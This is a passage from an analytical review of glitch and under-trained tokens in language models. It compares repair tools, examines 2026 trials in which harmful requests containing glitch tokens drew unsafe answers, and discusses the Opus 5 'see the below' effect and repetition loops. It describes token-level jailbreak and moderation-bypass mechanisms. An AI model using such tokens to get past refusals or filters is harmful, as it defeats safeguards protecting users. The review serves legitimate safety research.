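GlitchProber, a tool from Zhang and colleagues, repairs glitch tokens while the model is running. It finds MLP neurons whose values exceed a threshold for more than 99% of normal tokens, and neurons whose values stay at or below it for all of them. When a glitch token appears, it adds a fixed amount to the values of the first group and divides those of the second by a constant. In Llama 2, it makes these changes in layers 19 to 28 of 32, because changes closer to the output made the repair less effective.

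This repaired an average of 50.1% of glitch tokens across five models, ranging from 37.6% in Mistral 7B to 62.6% in Llama 2. It also lowered Llama 2's score on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, from 45.3% to 41.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on 3,000 examples of correct repetition lowered the score to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

GlitchEdit changes the embeddings instead and requires no training. Tang and colleagues developed it partly to reduce harmful answers. In the later comparison with GlitchPatch, they used a version that mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of one to ten neighbouring normal tokens. It tests different proportions and keeps a change only if the model's behaviour improves.

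GlitchCleaner, from Fan and colleagues, trains a small addition to the MLP weights of the later layers. The original weights W stay fixed, and the tool adds the product of two narrow matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + λ(α/r)AB

The rank r (the width of the narrow matrices) and the scaling factor α are both 4. The additions make up less than 0.1% of the model's parameters. The gate λ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so the model runs unchanged on all other prompts.

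Fan and colleagues report an average repair rate of 86.9% across five models, ranging from 69.4% in Gemma 2B to 94.8% in Mistral 7B. But they trained the addition on the same glitch tokens and prompt they used to test it, and supplied the correct answers during training. The repair rate therefore measures how well the model learned those answers rather than how it would handle the tokens in a new task. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed, and the model ran about 5% slower.

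Tang and colleagues compared all four methods on the same ten models, requiring a repaired token to pass all three tests:

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.6% | 382 | about 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.4% | 182 | none |
| GlitchCleaner | Added weights | 70.7% | 713 | about 1% |
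| GlitchPatch | Tokens in the input | 85.1% | 0 | under 0.1% |

The counts of broken tokens are out of almost 1.6 million normal entries, so all four methods are precise by this measure. The comparison is not independent, because the same group developed GlitchEdit and GlitchPatch and chose the settings for the other two. GlitchProber's rate is half what its developers reported. Differences between the models and in the wording of the prompts probably explain more of this gap than the stricter definition of success does, since the rate was still only 22.9% for tokens that had failed the repetition task.

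GlitchProber's speed also depends heavily on the implementation. Fan and colleagues measured a drop from 66 to 12 tokens per second with a simple version, far more than the 9.2% in the table.

### What a repair shows about the cause

A successful repair does not prove that the token was under-trained, because training a model on the right answers can correct a mistake whatever caused it. Fan and colleagues come close to treating repair as proof when they describe glitch tokens as "essentially untrained" and say that this helps explain why training on them works. They also point out that Mistral 7B had 2,539 glitch tokens in its first version and 1,020 in its third, and they attribute the drop to broader training data. But the later version may instead be better at following the instruction to repeat a string.

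GlitchEdit's successes suggest that many glitch tokens received some training. In the ten-model comparison, a token counted as fixed only if it passed the spelling test. Mixing in the embeddings of other words could hardly supply the exact letters if the token's own embedding contained nothing about the string, so the original embedding probably contained much of the necessary information in a form the model could not use reliably. The same argument applies to GlitchProber, which makes the same kind of adjustment for every token and so cannot add knowledge about a particular string.

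GlitchPatch's results also fit poorly with under-training as the general cause. The counts from Tang and colleagues imply that it fixed about 82% of the tokens that models failed to repeat and about 88% of those they repeated correctly but misspelled or miscounted, even though the second group shows weaker evidence of under-training. This difference would make sense if GlitchPatch works partly by making letters easier to identify.

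The opposite experiment would be to create an under-trained token and see whether it causes errors. A forum post, *nokens a potential method of investigating glitch tokens*, proposes inserting artificial vectors into a model's first layer as if they were tokens, but reports no results. Such a vector would have no training history and no associated string, so researchers could vary its length and direction freely.

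Lazić and colleagues came close to this when they withheld tokens from the training data of small Transformers. The models failed on logic problems containing those tokens, which is direct evidence that a lack of training on a token can cause errors, although only in small models and on artificial problems.

### The tokens that stay broken

GlitchPatch left 3,681 of Qwen3.8's 29,451 glitch tokens unrepaired. For 1,473 of these, or 5% of all the glitch tokens, the tool had no other split to try. They are mostly single bytes and other short units that can't be built from smaller working tokens. Some may well be untrained, since certain byte values never occur in valid text, but retokenizing can't test whether a better representation would help.

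Most of the others had at least one alternative, but none improved the model's answers enough to meet the tool's threshold. Setting the threshold to zero raised the fix rate only from 87.5% to 90.2%, so the threshold explains only some of the failures. If several ordinary splits of a string all fail, the original embedding is unlikely to be the only problem. The string may be difficult to spell in any form, or the model may be too weak for the task. The two Llama 3.1 models share a vocabulary, yet GlitchPatch left 15% of the 8B model's glitch tokens unrepaired and only 9% of the 70B model's, which supports the second explanation.

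The success rate also rises with the number of possible splits, from 85.4% for tokens with one to three alternatives to 98.7% for those with more than fifty. More alternatives give the search more chances to succeed, so this pattern is weak evidence about why the original tokens failed.

None of these figures measures how many of the definitely under-trained tokens GlitchPatch repaired. In Llama 3.1 8B, it repaired 18,722 glitch tokens and left 3,304 unrepaired. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B. If Llama 3.1 8B has about as many, GlitchPatch could have repaired all of them or none of them and still had the same overall repair rate.

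In theory, retokenization should help with under-trained tokens, because it replaces an unlearned embedding with several well-learned ones. To test this, researchers could split the rarest tokens in OLMo's published training data into common pieces, and compare the effect with that of splitting common words of similar length in the same way. None of these studies has made that comparison.

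## Safety trials: do these tokens lead to jailbreaks?

In two trials published in 2026, models often gave unsafe answers to harmful requests that contained glitch tokens, and repairing the tokens removed most of those answers. This is the best evidence so far that under-trained tokens lead to jailbreaks, but at least one of the trials used a very broad sample of glitch tokens, few of which are likely to be under-trained. The claim goes back largely to an observation from February 2024, which later papers repeated in stronger terms.

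### Why an unreadable token might prevent a refusal

Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals. The requests are mostly ordinary words, so the model learns to connect refusing with the activations that ordinary words produce. An under-trained token produces activations that training never shaped. If these activations interfere with those that normally lead to a refusal, the model may answer the request.

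Absence from safety training can't fully explain why an under-trained token might lead to a jailbreak. Most rare surnames and place names are also missing from the safety examples, but we wouldn't expect a harmful request to succeed because it mentions one. The main training places a rare but properly learned name close to other names, so what the model learned about those names carries over to it. An under-trained token has no meaningful neighbours from which this learning could carry over.

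The argument also requires refusal to be more fragile than comprehension, because a jailbreak succeeds only if the model fails to refuse and can still answer:

unsafe-output rate = share of requests not refused × share of those answered harmfully

Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers the other 2% in full. If a token cut the refusal rate to 50% but turned four out of five answers into nonsense, the unsafe-output rate would rise from 2% to 10%. If the token instead prevented every refusal but made every answer nonsense, the rate would fall to zero. Refusal may well be more fragile than the ability to write coherently, since a model learns refusal from far less text.

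The rival expectation is that an unreadable token only adds noise and so would not raise the unsafe-output rate. In a Transformer, a token with a near-zero vector acts much like a blank, and models that read glitch tokens in longer sentences still answered about nine out of ten questions about the other words. In a harmful request, the other words also reveal that the request is harmful. The model should therefore refuse as usual if the token leaves those words intact, and have trouble answering if the token garbles them.

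### Where the claim comes from

Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) used an automatic search to find inputs that made chat models misbehave, and a few glitch tokens kept recurring in the results. Their paper, *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, lists five for Llama 2 and describes these tokens as ones that "apparently induce behaviors that bypass intended model behavior".

Land and Bartolo later noted that several of the under-trained tokens they found in Llama 2 also appear in that work. They had confirmed only 20 such tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model's vocabulary of 32,000, so a search that picked tokens at random would hardly ever find several of them.

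However, a token can recur in successful attacks without causing their success. A search that changes many tokens at once may keep some that have no effect, or may favour certain tokens because of how it selects candidates. The attacks also had much broader aims than jailbreaks. Some tried to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, return a particular link or produce endless text, so "intended model behavior" here includes more than refusing harmful requests.

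A direct test would repeat the search without the glitch tokens and check whether it succeeded less often. Geiping and colleagues base their remarks about the tokens on frequency, not on such a comparison. Some of their other experiments come close. They allowed only symbols or only Chinese characters, which excluded all five listed tokens because these consist of Latin letters. The search still generally succeeded, so the five tokens are not necessary. But the restrictions also removed most of the ordinary vocabulary, so these experiments can't show whether glitch tokens make an attack easier.

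Later papers made the claim sound more certain. Land and Bartolo cite the 2024 observation when they write that under-trained tokens could "potentially" be used to get around a model's guardrails "more easily", a comparison that counting tokens can't support. Wu and colleagues write that glitch tokens can sometimes bypass content filters. This is a different claim from one about refusals, because a content filter is usually a separate program that checks what goes into or comes out of a model. Fan and colleagues attribute the finding that glitch tokens can lead to harmful outputs to "recent studies".

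In the GlitchPatch preprint, Tang and colleagues cite Li and colleagues, among others, to support a connection between glitch tokens and unsafe generation. That citation is especially weak support because Li and colleagues tested only repetition, spelling and length, and none of their five kinds of wrong answer involves complying with a harmful request.

All these passages support the claim with citations rather than new measurements. The documentation of garak, an open-source program that tests language models for security weaknesses, claims less. Its glitch-token test, which is off by default, tries 100 potential glitch tokens. The test's description warns that models may be unable to repeat these tokens and may perform less stably when they appear, but it doesn't mention refusals.

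### Attacks that need no under-trained tokens

Other research on attacks points to causes that have little to do with rarity. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) found that many of the tokens that worked in its attack were very common in training data, and attributed their effect to the contexts in which they appeared there. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026) traces gaps in safety training to the way BPE splits text. It reports that its attack success rates could shift by 18 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge, although the ranking of the results stayed the same.

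A token-level attack therefore does not require under-trained tokens. Under the context-based explanation, a common token would work because the model had learned a great deal about it, which is almost the opposite of the under-training explanation. Under-trained tokens could also enable attacks, but this requires direct evidence.

### Two trials with glitch tokens

Tang and colleagues presented the first trial at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. They report an average unsafe-output rate of 96.36% across the models they evaluated. After they repaired the tokens with GlitchEdit, which changes their embeddings, the rate fell to 2.87%.

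The second trial is part of the GlitchPatch preprint from October 2026, and five of its six authors also worked on the first. For each of three models, Tang and colleagues put a randomly chosen glitch token into each of 1,000 harmful requests. GPT-5.6-Terra judged whether the answers were unsafe. They then repeated the test with each of four repair methods:

| Model | No repair | GlitchProber | GlitchCleaner | GlitchEdit | GlitchPatch |
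|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 30.9% | 28.3% | 21.4% | 12.7% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 22.1% | 19.6% | 14.1% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.3% | 15.8% | 11.2% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Mean | 23.4% | 21.2% | 15.6% | 8.8% | 6.1% |

In total, the models gave 703 unsafe answers to 3,000 requests without a repair and 182 with GlitchPatch, a difference too large to be due to chance. GlitchPatch changes the tokens of a request but not its text, so the change of tokens must have caused the drop. This is hard to reconcile with the view that glitch tokens are only noise.

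The exact rates are less certain. The judge agreed with two human annotators on 93% of a random sample of 100 answers. Even a judge that called every answer safe would have agreed with them on about 77% of the answers without a repair, because about that share were safe. The 7% disagreement is larger than the 6.1% of answers that remained unsafe after the best repair. The judge's errors are unlikely to explain the 17-point fall, but they could easily account for the difference between GlitchEdit and GlitchPatch.

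The models also had to stop after 64 tokens, roughly 50 English words, so the judge saw only the beginning of longer answers. This could make the rate too high, because an answer that starts by complying may break down or turn into a refusal, or too low, because one that starts harmlessly may become harmful later. Geiping and colleagues, for example, saw chat models give an unwanted reply and then take it back.

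An unsafe answer might not be a jailbreak, because glitch tokens can make a model produce hostile or offensive text unrelated to the request, as davinci-instruct-beta's insults showed in 2023. Tang and colleagues say the judge used a fixed prompt, but they don't say whether it counted such text as unsafe.

### Why the two rates differ so much

According to the October preprint, its protocol follows the August trial and its result reproduces earlier findings. The effect was in the same direction in both trials, but the unsafe-output rate was 96% in one and 23% in the other. Tang and colleagues do not discuss this difference.

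A difference between judges is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap between the two trials. Even if the higher rate were 18 points too high and the lower rate 18 points too low, a gap of 37 points would remain. Differences between the models tested could explain some of the gap, since the October trial covered only three models and their rates ranged from 17% to 31%.

The choice of tokens could matter more. The October trial drew its tokens evenly from everything that the detection test had flagged, including many tokens that the models could repeat without trouble. A trial limited to the most disruptive tokens would give a higher rate. The way a trial counts successes matters too. If each attempt works 23.4% of the time and a trial counts a request as unsafe when any of 12 independent attempts works, the rate rises to 96%:

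1 − (1 − 0.234)^12 = 0.96

This only illustrates how strongly the scoring rule can affect the result, and the August trial may have used a different rule.

GlitchEdit's results also suggest that the two trials measured different things. It removed 97% of the unsafe answers in August but 62% in October, partly because in October it found no working repair for about 40% of the glitch tokens and left those unchanged. The August tokens may have been easier to repair, or the edits may have been chosen by a different standard.

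### The missing comparison

The October trial's results do not include the models' answers to the same harmful requests with an ordinary token in place of the glitch token, or with no added token. Either comparison would show how much the glitch token adds. Models sometimes answer harmful requests that contain nothing unusual, so some of the 703 unsafe answers would probably have occurred without glitch tokens.

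The repaired requests fill part of this gap. GlitchPatch fixed an average of 87% of the glitch tokens in these three models. If the tokens it couldn't fix kept producing unsafe answers at the original rate, they would account for about half of the remaining 6.1% unsafe-output rate, and the rate for the repaired tokens would be about 3%. The models evidently refuse almost all of these requests when they receive the strings in pieces they can read, so they would not have given most of the original unsafe answers without the glitch tokens.

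There are still two explanations for the drop. The glitch tokens may have weakened refusals, or the new splits may have strengthened them. An unusual split can lower a model's performance on ordinary tasks, so it might also make a harmful answer less coherent or a refusal more likely. If so, splitting an ordinary word in the same request would lower the unsafe-output rate too. A complete trial would need several versions of each request:

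| Added to the same harmful request | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How often the model answers such requests anyway |
| An ordinary token of similar length and script | The effect of any word that doesn't belong there |
| The same ordinary token, split differently | The effect of an unusual split |
| A glitch token that is common in the training data | The effect of a token the model handles badly despite seeing it often |
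| A token that is almost absent from the training data | The effect of under-training |

The ordinary token is particularly important because an irrelevant word makes a request look odd even if the model has learned the word well, and this oddness alone could affect refusals. Repairing a glitch token doesn't test for this, because the string is still out of place after the repair.

### Repeating a token and refusing a request

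The repair methods differ in a way that says something about the cause. If models gave unsafe answers because they couldn't repeat or spell a token, each method should remove about the same share of unsafe answers as it fixes of glitch tokens. The table gives averages for the three models in the October trial:

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Unsafe answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
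| GlitchProber | Activations in later layers | 26% | 9% |
| GlitchCleaner | Weights in later layers | 73% | 34% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 60% | 62% |
| GlitchPatch | Tokens in the input | 87% | 74% |

GlitchCleaner fixed more tokens than GlitchEdit but left almost twice as many unsafe answers. A model can therefore learn to repeat a token correctly and still give unsafe answers when the token appears in a harmful request.

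The two methods that change what enters the model removed unsafe answers roughly in proportion to the number of tokens they fixed. The two that intervene in later layers removed far fewer, possibly because the token's embedding disturbs the model early on, and a later correction helps the model repeat the token without undoing the effect on refusals. This would support the part of the argument that attributes the problem to the embedding.

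Four methods are too few to establish this, and they differ in other ways. Tang and colleagues note that GlitchEdit targets unsafe behaviour directly, which could explain its advantage over GlitchCleaner. An embedding can also be poor without being under-trained, because a model can represent a token's spelling badly even when the token appears often in the training data.

### How many of the tokens were under-trained?

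The October trial sampled from GlitchQuiz's broad lists, which cover between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary. The list for Llama 3.1 70B has 15,878 tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed 462 under-trained tokens in the model's predecessor, Llama 3 70B, whose vocabulary is the same size. If Llama 3.1 70B has about as many and they are all on the list, a random sample of 1,000 tokens from the list would contain about 29 under-trained tokens.

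Llama 3.1 70B gave 173 unsafe answers. The 29 under-trained tokens in the sample could account for at most about a sixth of them. Even if the strict threshold behind the count of 462 missed four out of every five under-trained tokens, the sample would contain only about 145, still fewer than the number of unsafe answers.

The mismatch is greater for Mistral 7B. Land and Bartolo confirmed 53 under-trained tokens in version 0.3, while version 0.2 has 6,240 glitch tokens. If version 0.2 has a similar number of under-trained tokens, a sample of 1,000 of its glitch tokens would contain only eight or nine of them, compared with 309 unsafe answers.

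Most of the unsafe answers must therefore have involved tokens that are not under-trained in the strict sense. The trial is evidence about tokens that models handle badly for any reason. Under-trained tokens may be more dangerous than the rest, less dangerous or the same, but the average would hardly show their effect. A token that the model can't process at all might even be safer than one it processes partly, if the first acts like a blank and the second causes the model to misinterpret the prompt.

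Researchers could begin to test this with the trial's data by ranking each model's 1,000 tokens by an embedding score and checking whether the unsafe-output rate is higher for less-trained tokens. The Llama and Mistral samples probably contain too few strictly under-trained tokens for a firm answer, so researchers would need to add more.

### Do the effects carry over to other models?

Tang and colleagues also report that glitch tokens create safety risks across model families and tokenizers, and in commercial models and moderation systems. They present this as a sign that the problem is widespread. But transfer between tokenizers would be surprising if under-trained embeddings were the cause.

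Suppose one model's vocabulary contains "xqz" as a single under-trained token, while another model's tokenizer splits the string into "x", "q" and "z". If both models answer a harmful request containing "xqz", the under-trained token can't explain the second model's answer, because that model never uses it. The strangeness of the string or the wording around it may have caused the answer, or the model may have answered the request even without the string.

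Whether a model fails to repeat a string seems to depend on its tokenizer. Land and Bartolo used the tokenizer that Anthropic published for Claude 2 to find strings that were probably under-trained. Some caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none affected the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer. They also found that Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, while its "large" model failed on strings that are typically under-trained in Mistral's own smaller models. This fits evidence from a leak that the medium model was based on Llama 2.

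Failures don't always transfer between models that share a tokenizer either. Although Llama 3.1 8B and 70B have the same vocabulary, at least 6,148 tokens cause failures in the 8B model but not in the 70B model.

A jailbreak that transfers between models with different tokenizers could still involve under-trained embeddings if the vocabularies overlap. Land and Bartolo report that Qwen and Llama 3 both extended the vocabulary OpenAI used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that Llama 3 shares many under-trained tokens with other models that use that vocabulary. A string can therefore be a single poorly learned token in models from three companies. To test whether this explains the transfer, researchers could check how each model splits the string, then compare its effect in models that keep it whole and models that break it into common pieces.

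Moderation systems usually label text as acceptable or harmful and do not answer requests. If an added string makes one of them miss a harmful request, it has caused a classification error but has not jailbroken a chat model, which might still refuse the request. The error could help an attacker if the moderation system is the only safeguard.

### Glitches that survive safety training

An informal experiment with a modified version of GPT-2 XL suggests that a model can resist jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to glitch tokens. The person who trained the model reported that it had become able to withstand various jailbreaks. But prompts made up only of certain glitch tokens still caused it to produce long, repetitive lists of names from games and mythology. The experimenter tried two such prompts 200 times each and concluded that they always triggered this behaviour.

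This is to be expected from the theory of training. If a token does not occur in the safety training examples, they do not teach the model what the token means. The model can learn to refuse harmful requests while its response to the token stays much the same.

The lists of names were not jailbreaks, however, because the prompts asked for nothing harmful. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model would still have refused harmful requests that contained glitch tokens. It was also a single test of an old, small model, and the evidence that the model resists jailbreaks comes from the person who trained it.

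## Reports from deployed systems

Most people use language models through websites and APIs that hide the weights, the training data and often the tokenizer, so they can only send text and read the reply. Many faults can produce the same wrong reply, and only some of them involve under-trained tokens.

### Testing closed models with prompts alone

Land and Bartolo tested closed models from Mistral, Anthropic and OpenAI by asking for help with a Python program. The program listed several "passwords" per line, and the model had to put each one on its own line without changing any. The passwords were suspected under-trained tokens. Other prompts worked too, but code produced fewer false alarms. Land and Bartolo put a label in front of some passwords, partly because models often drop a space after a quotation mark even when the token is ordinary.

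Land and Bartolo chose the strings based on what each company had published. OpenAI's tokenizers are public, and Qwen and Llama 3 extend one of them, so they could try tokens already confirmed as under-trained in open models, such as "useRalative". For Claude 2, they had a tokenizer but no related open model, so they looked for long tokens contained in even longer ones, such as "TrileptonPatTuple" in "TrileptonPatTupleMC". The shorter token in such a pair is probably a leftover from merging.

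Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the strings. Some replies contained a different string instead of the original, and the model then failed to distinguish the two. Others broke down into repetition. In one published example, a model's reply described three different passwords as identical. GPT-4o has a larger vocabulary with problem tokens of its own, including phrases that seem to come from Chinese advertisements.

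These tests show that a model cannot copy a string, but not how often the string occurred in its training data, so the evidence for under-training is indirect. The strings that caused problems in Claude 2.1 no longer did so in Claude 3, which apparently uses a different tokenizer. But the Claude 3 models were also more capable in general, which may explain part of the improvement. For OpenAI's models, under-training is inferred from open models with a similar vocabulary, but a token that is rare in Llama 3's training data may not be rare in GPT-4's. Land and Bartolo also give examples for the closed models rather than failure rates, so their tests do not show how common such tokens are.

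### What gpt-oss revealed about GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI released two models with downloadable weights, described in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Lennart Finke used them to study OpenAI's commercial models in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025). He explains that all OpenAI models since GPT-4o, including GPT-5, share a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. Researchers can therefore use the gpt-oss embeddings to choose which tokens to try on GPT-5, whose own embeddings are hidden.

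Finke first measured the length of every row in the embedding table. About 936 rows were very short, which suggests that their tokens never occurred in training. These tokens make up just under 0.5% of the vocabulary, within the range that Land and Bartolo found in older models. But nearly all of them are reserved entries or single bytes, which a user would hardly ever produce by typing.

The tokens that caused trouble had unusually long rows. The longest outside English included phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites and a few words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. Finke points out that weight decay should have shrunk these rows if the tokens had never occurred, and he does not settle why they are long. The tokens may have occurred a handful of times. Adam scales up the updates of rare tokens, so a few appearances might change a row a lot. Nobody has tested this explanation,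 and a commenter on Finke's post warned that length depends on many factors besides frequency.

When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The answer conflicts with the input but is close to it in meaning. As with the German fragment "ispiele", the model seems to have learned something about the token's meaning but not its exact form.

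Finke then took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows and asked several models, four times per token, to translate each one into English and name its language. Of the 49 tokens in his published results, GPT-5 was right every time on 18 and wrong every time on 19. The smaller GPT-5 mini was always right on 4 and always wrong on 32. The two models share a tokenizer, so unless OpenAI trained them on very different data, the model's ability matters as well as the vocabulary.

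As a control, he asked Claude 4 the same questions, and it answered correctly every time, so the phrases are not too obscure or garbled for a language model to translate. The comparison doesn't isolate the tokens as the cause, because Claude's training data also differs.

Finke also checked whether the models did better on strings that are more common online. The number of correct answers rose with the number of search results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with a rank correlation of 0.448 (1 would mean the two orders match perfectly). The under-training explanation predicts this correlation, but one would also expect it if the models knew less about rarer phrases, however well they could read them.

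These results are the best evidence that rare tokens still cause misreadings in a recent commercial model. They are not evidence about jailbreaks. Finke notes that GPT-5 explained a sexually explicit phrase without refusing, but asking for a translation is not a harmful request.

### Claude Opus 5 and the unfinished message

In late July 2026, users found that a short message could make Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 5, answer questions that nobody had asked. Luke Nicholls, a researcher who studies delusions associated with AI, reconstructs the events in *What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026). Versions of the trick appeared on X on 27 July. Two days later, another post popularised the prompt "see the below —", which refers to text below but includes none. Claude's replies included stories, mathematics and messages written as if by a user.

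Nicholls received an accurate short biography of his late father. He thinks it very unlikely that the model was leaking other users' conversations, which some people suspected. The replies contained details of his own life, many of which were in the notes that Claude's chat service saves about each user and passes to the model. Even the supposed user messages were full of expressions the model often uses.

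In the GlitchPatch preprint, Tang and colleagues name Opus 5 as a current model in which glitch tokens persist, citing the LessWrong post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026). But Hruss proposes a different cause. He suggests that the model treats the user's message as unfinished and completes it, as a base model would with any text, instead of replying as a chat model normally does.

Hruss gives two observations in support. When asked why it had written something, the model consistently attributed the text to the user. When Hruss changed the prompt to "see the math proof below", the model produced a proof.

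The most systematic tests come from a blogger who published Austin's Nerdy Things' *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (2026). The blogger had Claude itself run 649 trials through Amazon's cloud service and another 720 through Anthropic's own API. One set of 72 trials compared messages that consisted of little more than punctuation:

| Entire message | Average length of reply, in tokens |
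|---|---|
| "##" | 1,849 |
| "---" | 1,326 |
| "___" | 666 |
| "***" | 254 |
| "--" | 96 |
| "-" | 91 |
| "hi" | 34 |

The first four are formatting marks in Markdown, a notation in which "##" starts a heading and "---" draws a line across the page. The blogger concludes that the effect depends on Markdown's grammar, but that can't be the full explanation, because ">" starts a quotation and "1." starts a list, and neither had any effect. The averages are also imprecise, since each comes from only about five trials and the replies to ten identical "---" messages ranged from 17 to 4,867 tokens.

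Under-trained tokens probably don't explain these results. Software documentation is full of headings and dividing lines, so the marks used to make them must be very common in training data that includes code and web pages. The words in "see the below" are common too.

A further experiment kept the message "---" and changed only the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives the model before the user's message. The model wrote a document in 7 to 10 of 12 trials without a system prompt, and in 9 of 12 with "You are a helpful assistant". With one line saying that it was chatting with a user, it wrote a document in 0 of 24 trials and instead asked what the user wanted. That line supplied the information a model would need if it had mistaken the message for part of a document. Context can sometimes make up for a poor embedding, but this line contained no information about what "---"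 means.

Some replies also show that the model had read the message accurately. The blogger sent the opening of a web page's settings, ending with the word "post". Several replies began with "_id", "_title" or "_categories", which complete setting names such as "post_title", so the model must have recognised the last word. In contrast, the model asked for clarification in all 12 trials with "The quick brown fo", a sentence broken off mid-word.

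Some evidence still supports the token explanation. Two LessWrong readers could reproduce the effect only after changing the kind of dash, so the exact characters matter. If "glitch token" means any token that causes anomalous output, "---" might qualify. But none of these posts includes results from running GlitchPatch's tests of repetition, spelling and length on Opus 5. Reproducing the effect also depended on the service. One reader failed more than 30 times on Claude's website and then succeeded through the API, where there may be no system prompt describing a chat.

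The unfinished-message explanation fits these observations much better, although only Anthropic could confirm it by examining the model. Opus 5 is therefore a good example of input-conflicting output but a poor example of an under-trained token.

### Was the Opus 5 effect a jailbreak?

The posts disagree about whether the effect bypasses the model's safety training. Austin's Nerdy Things says it was not a jailbreak, citing a reply in which the model wrote, without being asked, that removing a model's constraints would not liberate it. Nicholls disputes that the safety training stayed intact, because the model gave him disturbing scenes, including one in which a character based on him described taking an overdose. In his trials, however, the Claude character never gave in when the model wrote scenes in which someone pressed it for harmful help. A commenter on LessWrong says the trick can get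 past the model's guardrails but gives no example.

Anthropic's API complicated the tests further by blocking some harmless text. In 10.7% of its 720 trials, it stopped the reply as a refusal, sometimes after the model had written part of it. The title "Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" led to a refusal in all 12 trials. There were no refusals when the number was removed or "Cartographer" was replaced with "Blacksmith", so no single token can explain them. Someone outside the company cannot easily tell whether the model or a separate filter caused the refusals. Counting refusals in a deployed system measures the whole system, not only the model's safety training.

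### GPT-6 and repetition loops

Tang and colleagues cite a bug report for GPT-6 from OpenAI's developer forum, titled "ChatGPT 6 (High) infinite token repetition loop". They tested only open-weight models, so their experiments provide no evidence about GPT-6. The bug report's title describes a symptom that can have several causes.

Under-trained tokens are one possible cause, since they drove some of OpenAI's older models into repetition in Land and Bartolo's tests. But other reports describe loops on very common tokens:

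- In *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a user of the programming tool Cursor describes Claude Opus 4.6 writing "are" about a thousand times. A reply calls this a known issue that had also affected DeepSeek and Codex models.
- *Repeated Word Filling Context Window During Translation* describes GPT-4.1 nano repeating "systemic".
- In *Kimi K2.6 Enters Infinite Repetition Loop (Spamming "!") when thinking*, the model writes exclamation marks until it runs out of space.

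A user in *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3* reports fixing a loop of "end.end.end" and blames a setting that forces the model's answers into a fixed data format. This setting limits which tokens the model can write next, so the model can get stuck if none of the permitted tokens fits what it was about to write. This is one user's diagnosis, but if it is right, the loop could occur without any fault in the embeddings.

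*Gemini 2.5 Pro enters infinite "\b" repetition loop (65k+ tokens billed)* (2026) describes the best candidate for a failure involving a rare token. The model wrote backspace characters until it reached its output limit, and the user had to pay for about 65,000 of them. Backspace seldom appears in ordinary text, and Land and Bartolo found that it seems to be untrained in GPT-2. However, an untrained token has a low output score, so rarity alone does not explain why a model would write one. The report does not establish a cause.

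The repeated token may also have nothing to do with how the loop started. Once a model has written the same token many times, the repetition itself makes that token more likely to come next. To attribute the GPT-6 loop to an under-trained token, someone would need to find a rare token in the prompt, run the prompt many times with and without it, and check that an equally odd string of common tokens does not have the same effect.

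### Disclosure and repairs

In August 2026, Tang and colleagues said they had disclosed their findings to nine affected providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper's abstract does not mention any response, so it does not show whether the providers agreed with the researchers about the cause or the risk.

Some developers have acted on more specific reports. Land and Bartolo told Google's Gemma team that its tokenizer split up special entries for HTML tags, and the team released a fix. Yi had the same problem, and its developers advised people not to use the affected version of the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo also traced some odd tokens in Cohere's models to an open-source program that processes Wikipedia pages. They submitted a correction, which the program's maintainers released. These were clear software errors that the developers could reproduce. Removing a rare token from a finished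 model is harder because deleting its merge rule can break ordinary words.

Anthropic may have changed something in response to the Opus 5 reports. After 2 August, Nicholls could no longer trigger the effect reliably in that model, although it still worked in the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic had not commented publicly when he wrote. Even if it did fix the behaviour, that would not identify the cause, since a line in the system prompt could stop it without changing the tokenizer or embeddings.

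Land and Bartolo recommend that developers check for problems before training the full model. Developers can look for unreachable tokens, process text the same way at every stage, and search for under-trained tokens after a small trial run. Finke suggests leaving uncommon strings out of the vocabulary.

### The glitch test in garak

Testers can also look for glitch tokens in a finished system with the open-source scanner garak. Its glitch test asks the model to repeat a string, using six wordings of the request, and the stated goal is to "make the model fail to repeat a word". The shorter version of the test, which is off by default, tries 100 strings from garak's list, and a longer version tries them all.

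The list is mostly strings discovered in GPT-3 in 2023, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " petertodd". A newer tokenizer may split many of them into common pieces, so a current model could pass the whole test and still have hundreds of under-trained tokens of its own. A useful test for a new model needs a list built from that model's tokenizer.

### Has anyone been harmed?

None of these reports documents a person or organisation harmed by an under-trained token. The user who paid for the backspaces lost money, but nobody has shown that a rare token was the cause. Nicholls found some of the Opus 5 replies upsetting, but the evidence suggests that the model misread the conversation rather than a token.

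A lack of reports is weak evidence that under-trained tokens rarely cause harm. If a model misreads an unusual product name and describes the wrong product, the user has no reason to suspect the tokenizer. Even a user who investigates the error can seldom check how the text was split or how often the model saw each token in training. Harm could also go unnoticed inside a company's automated system, where no person reads the intermediate steps.

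The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence against conspicuous failures than against quiet ones. Users noticed the Opus 5 effect, shared it and began measuring it within about a day. If under-trained tokens often caused bizarre replies to common prompts, someone would probably have documented it just as quickly. Quiet errors about obscure names could be much more common without anyone noticing.
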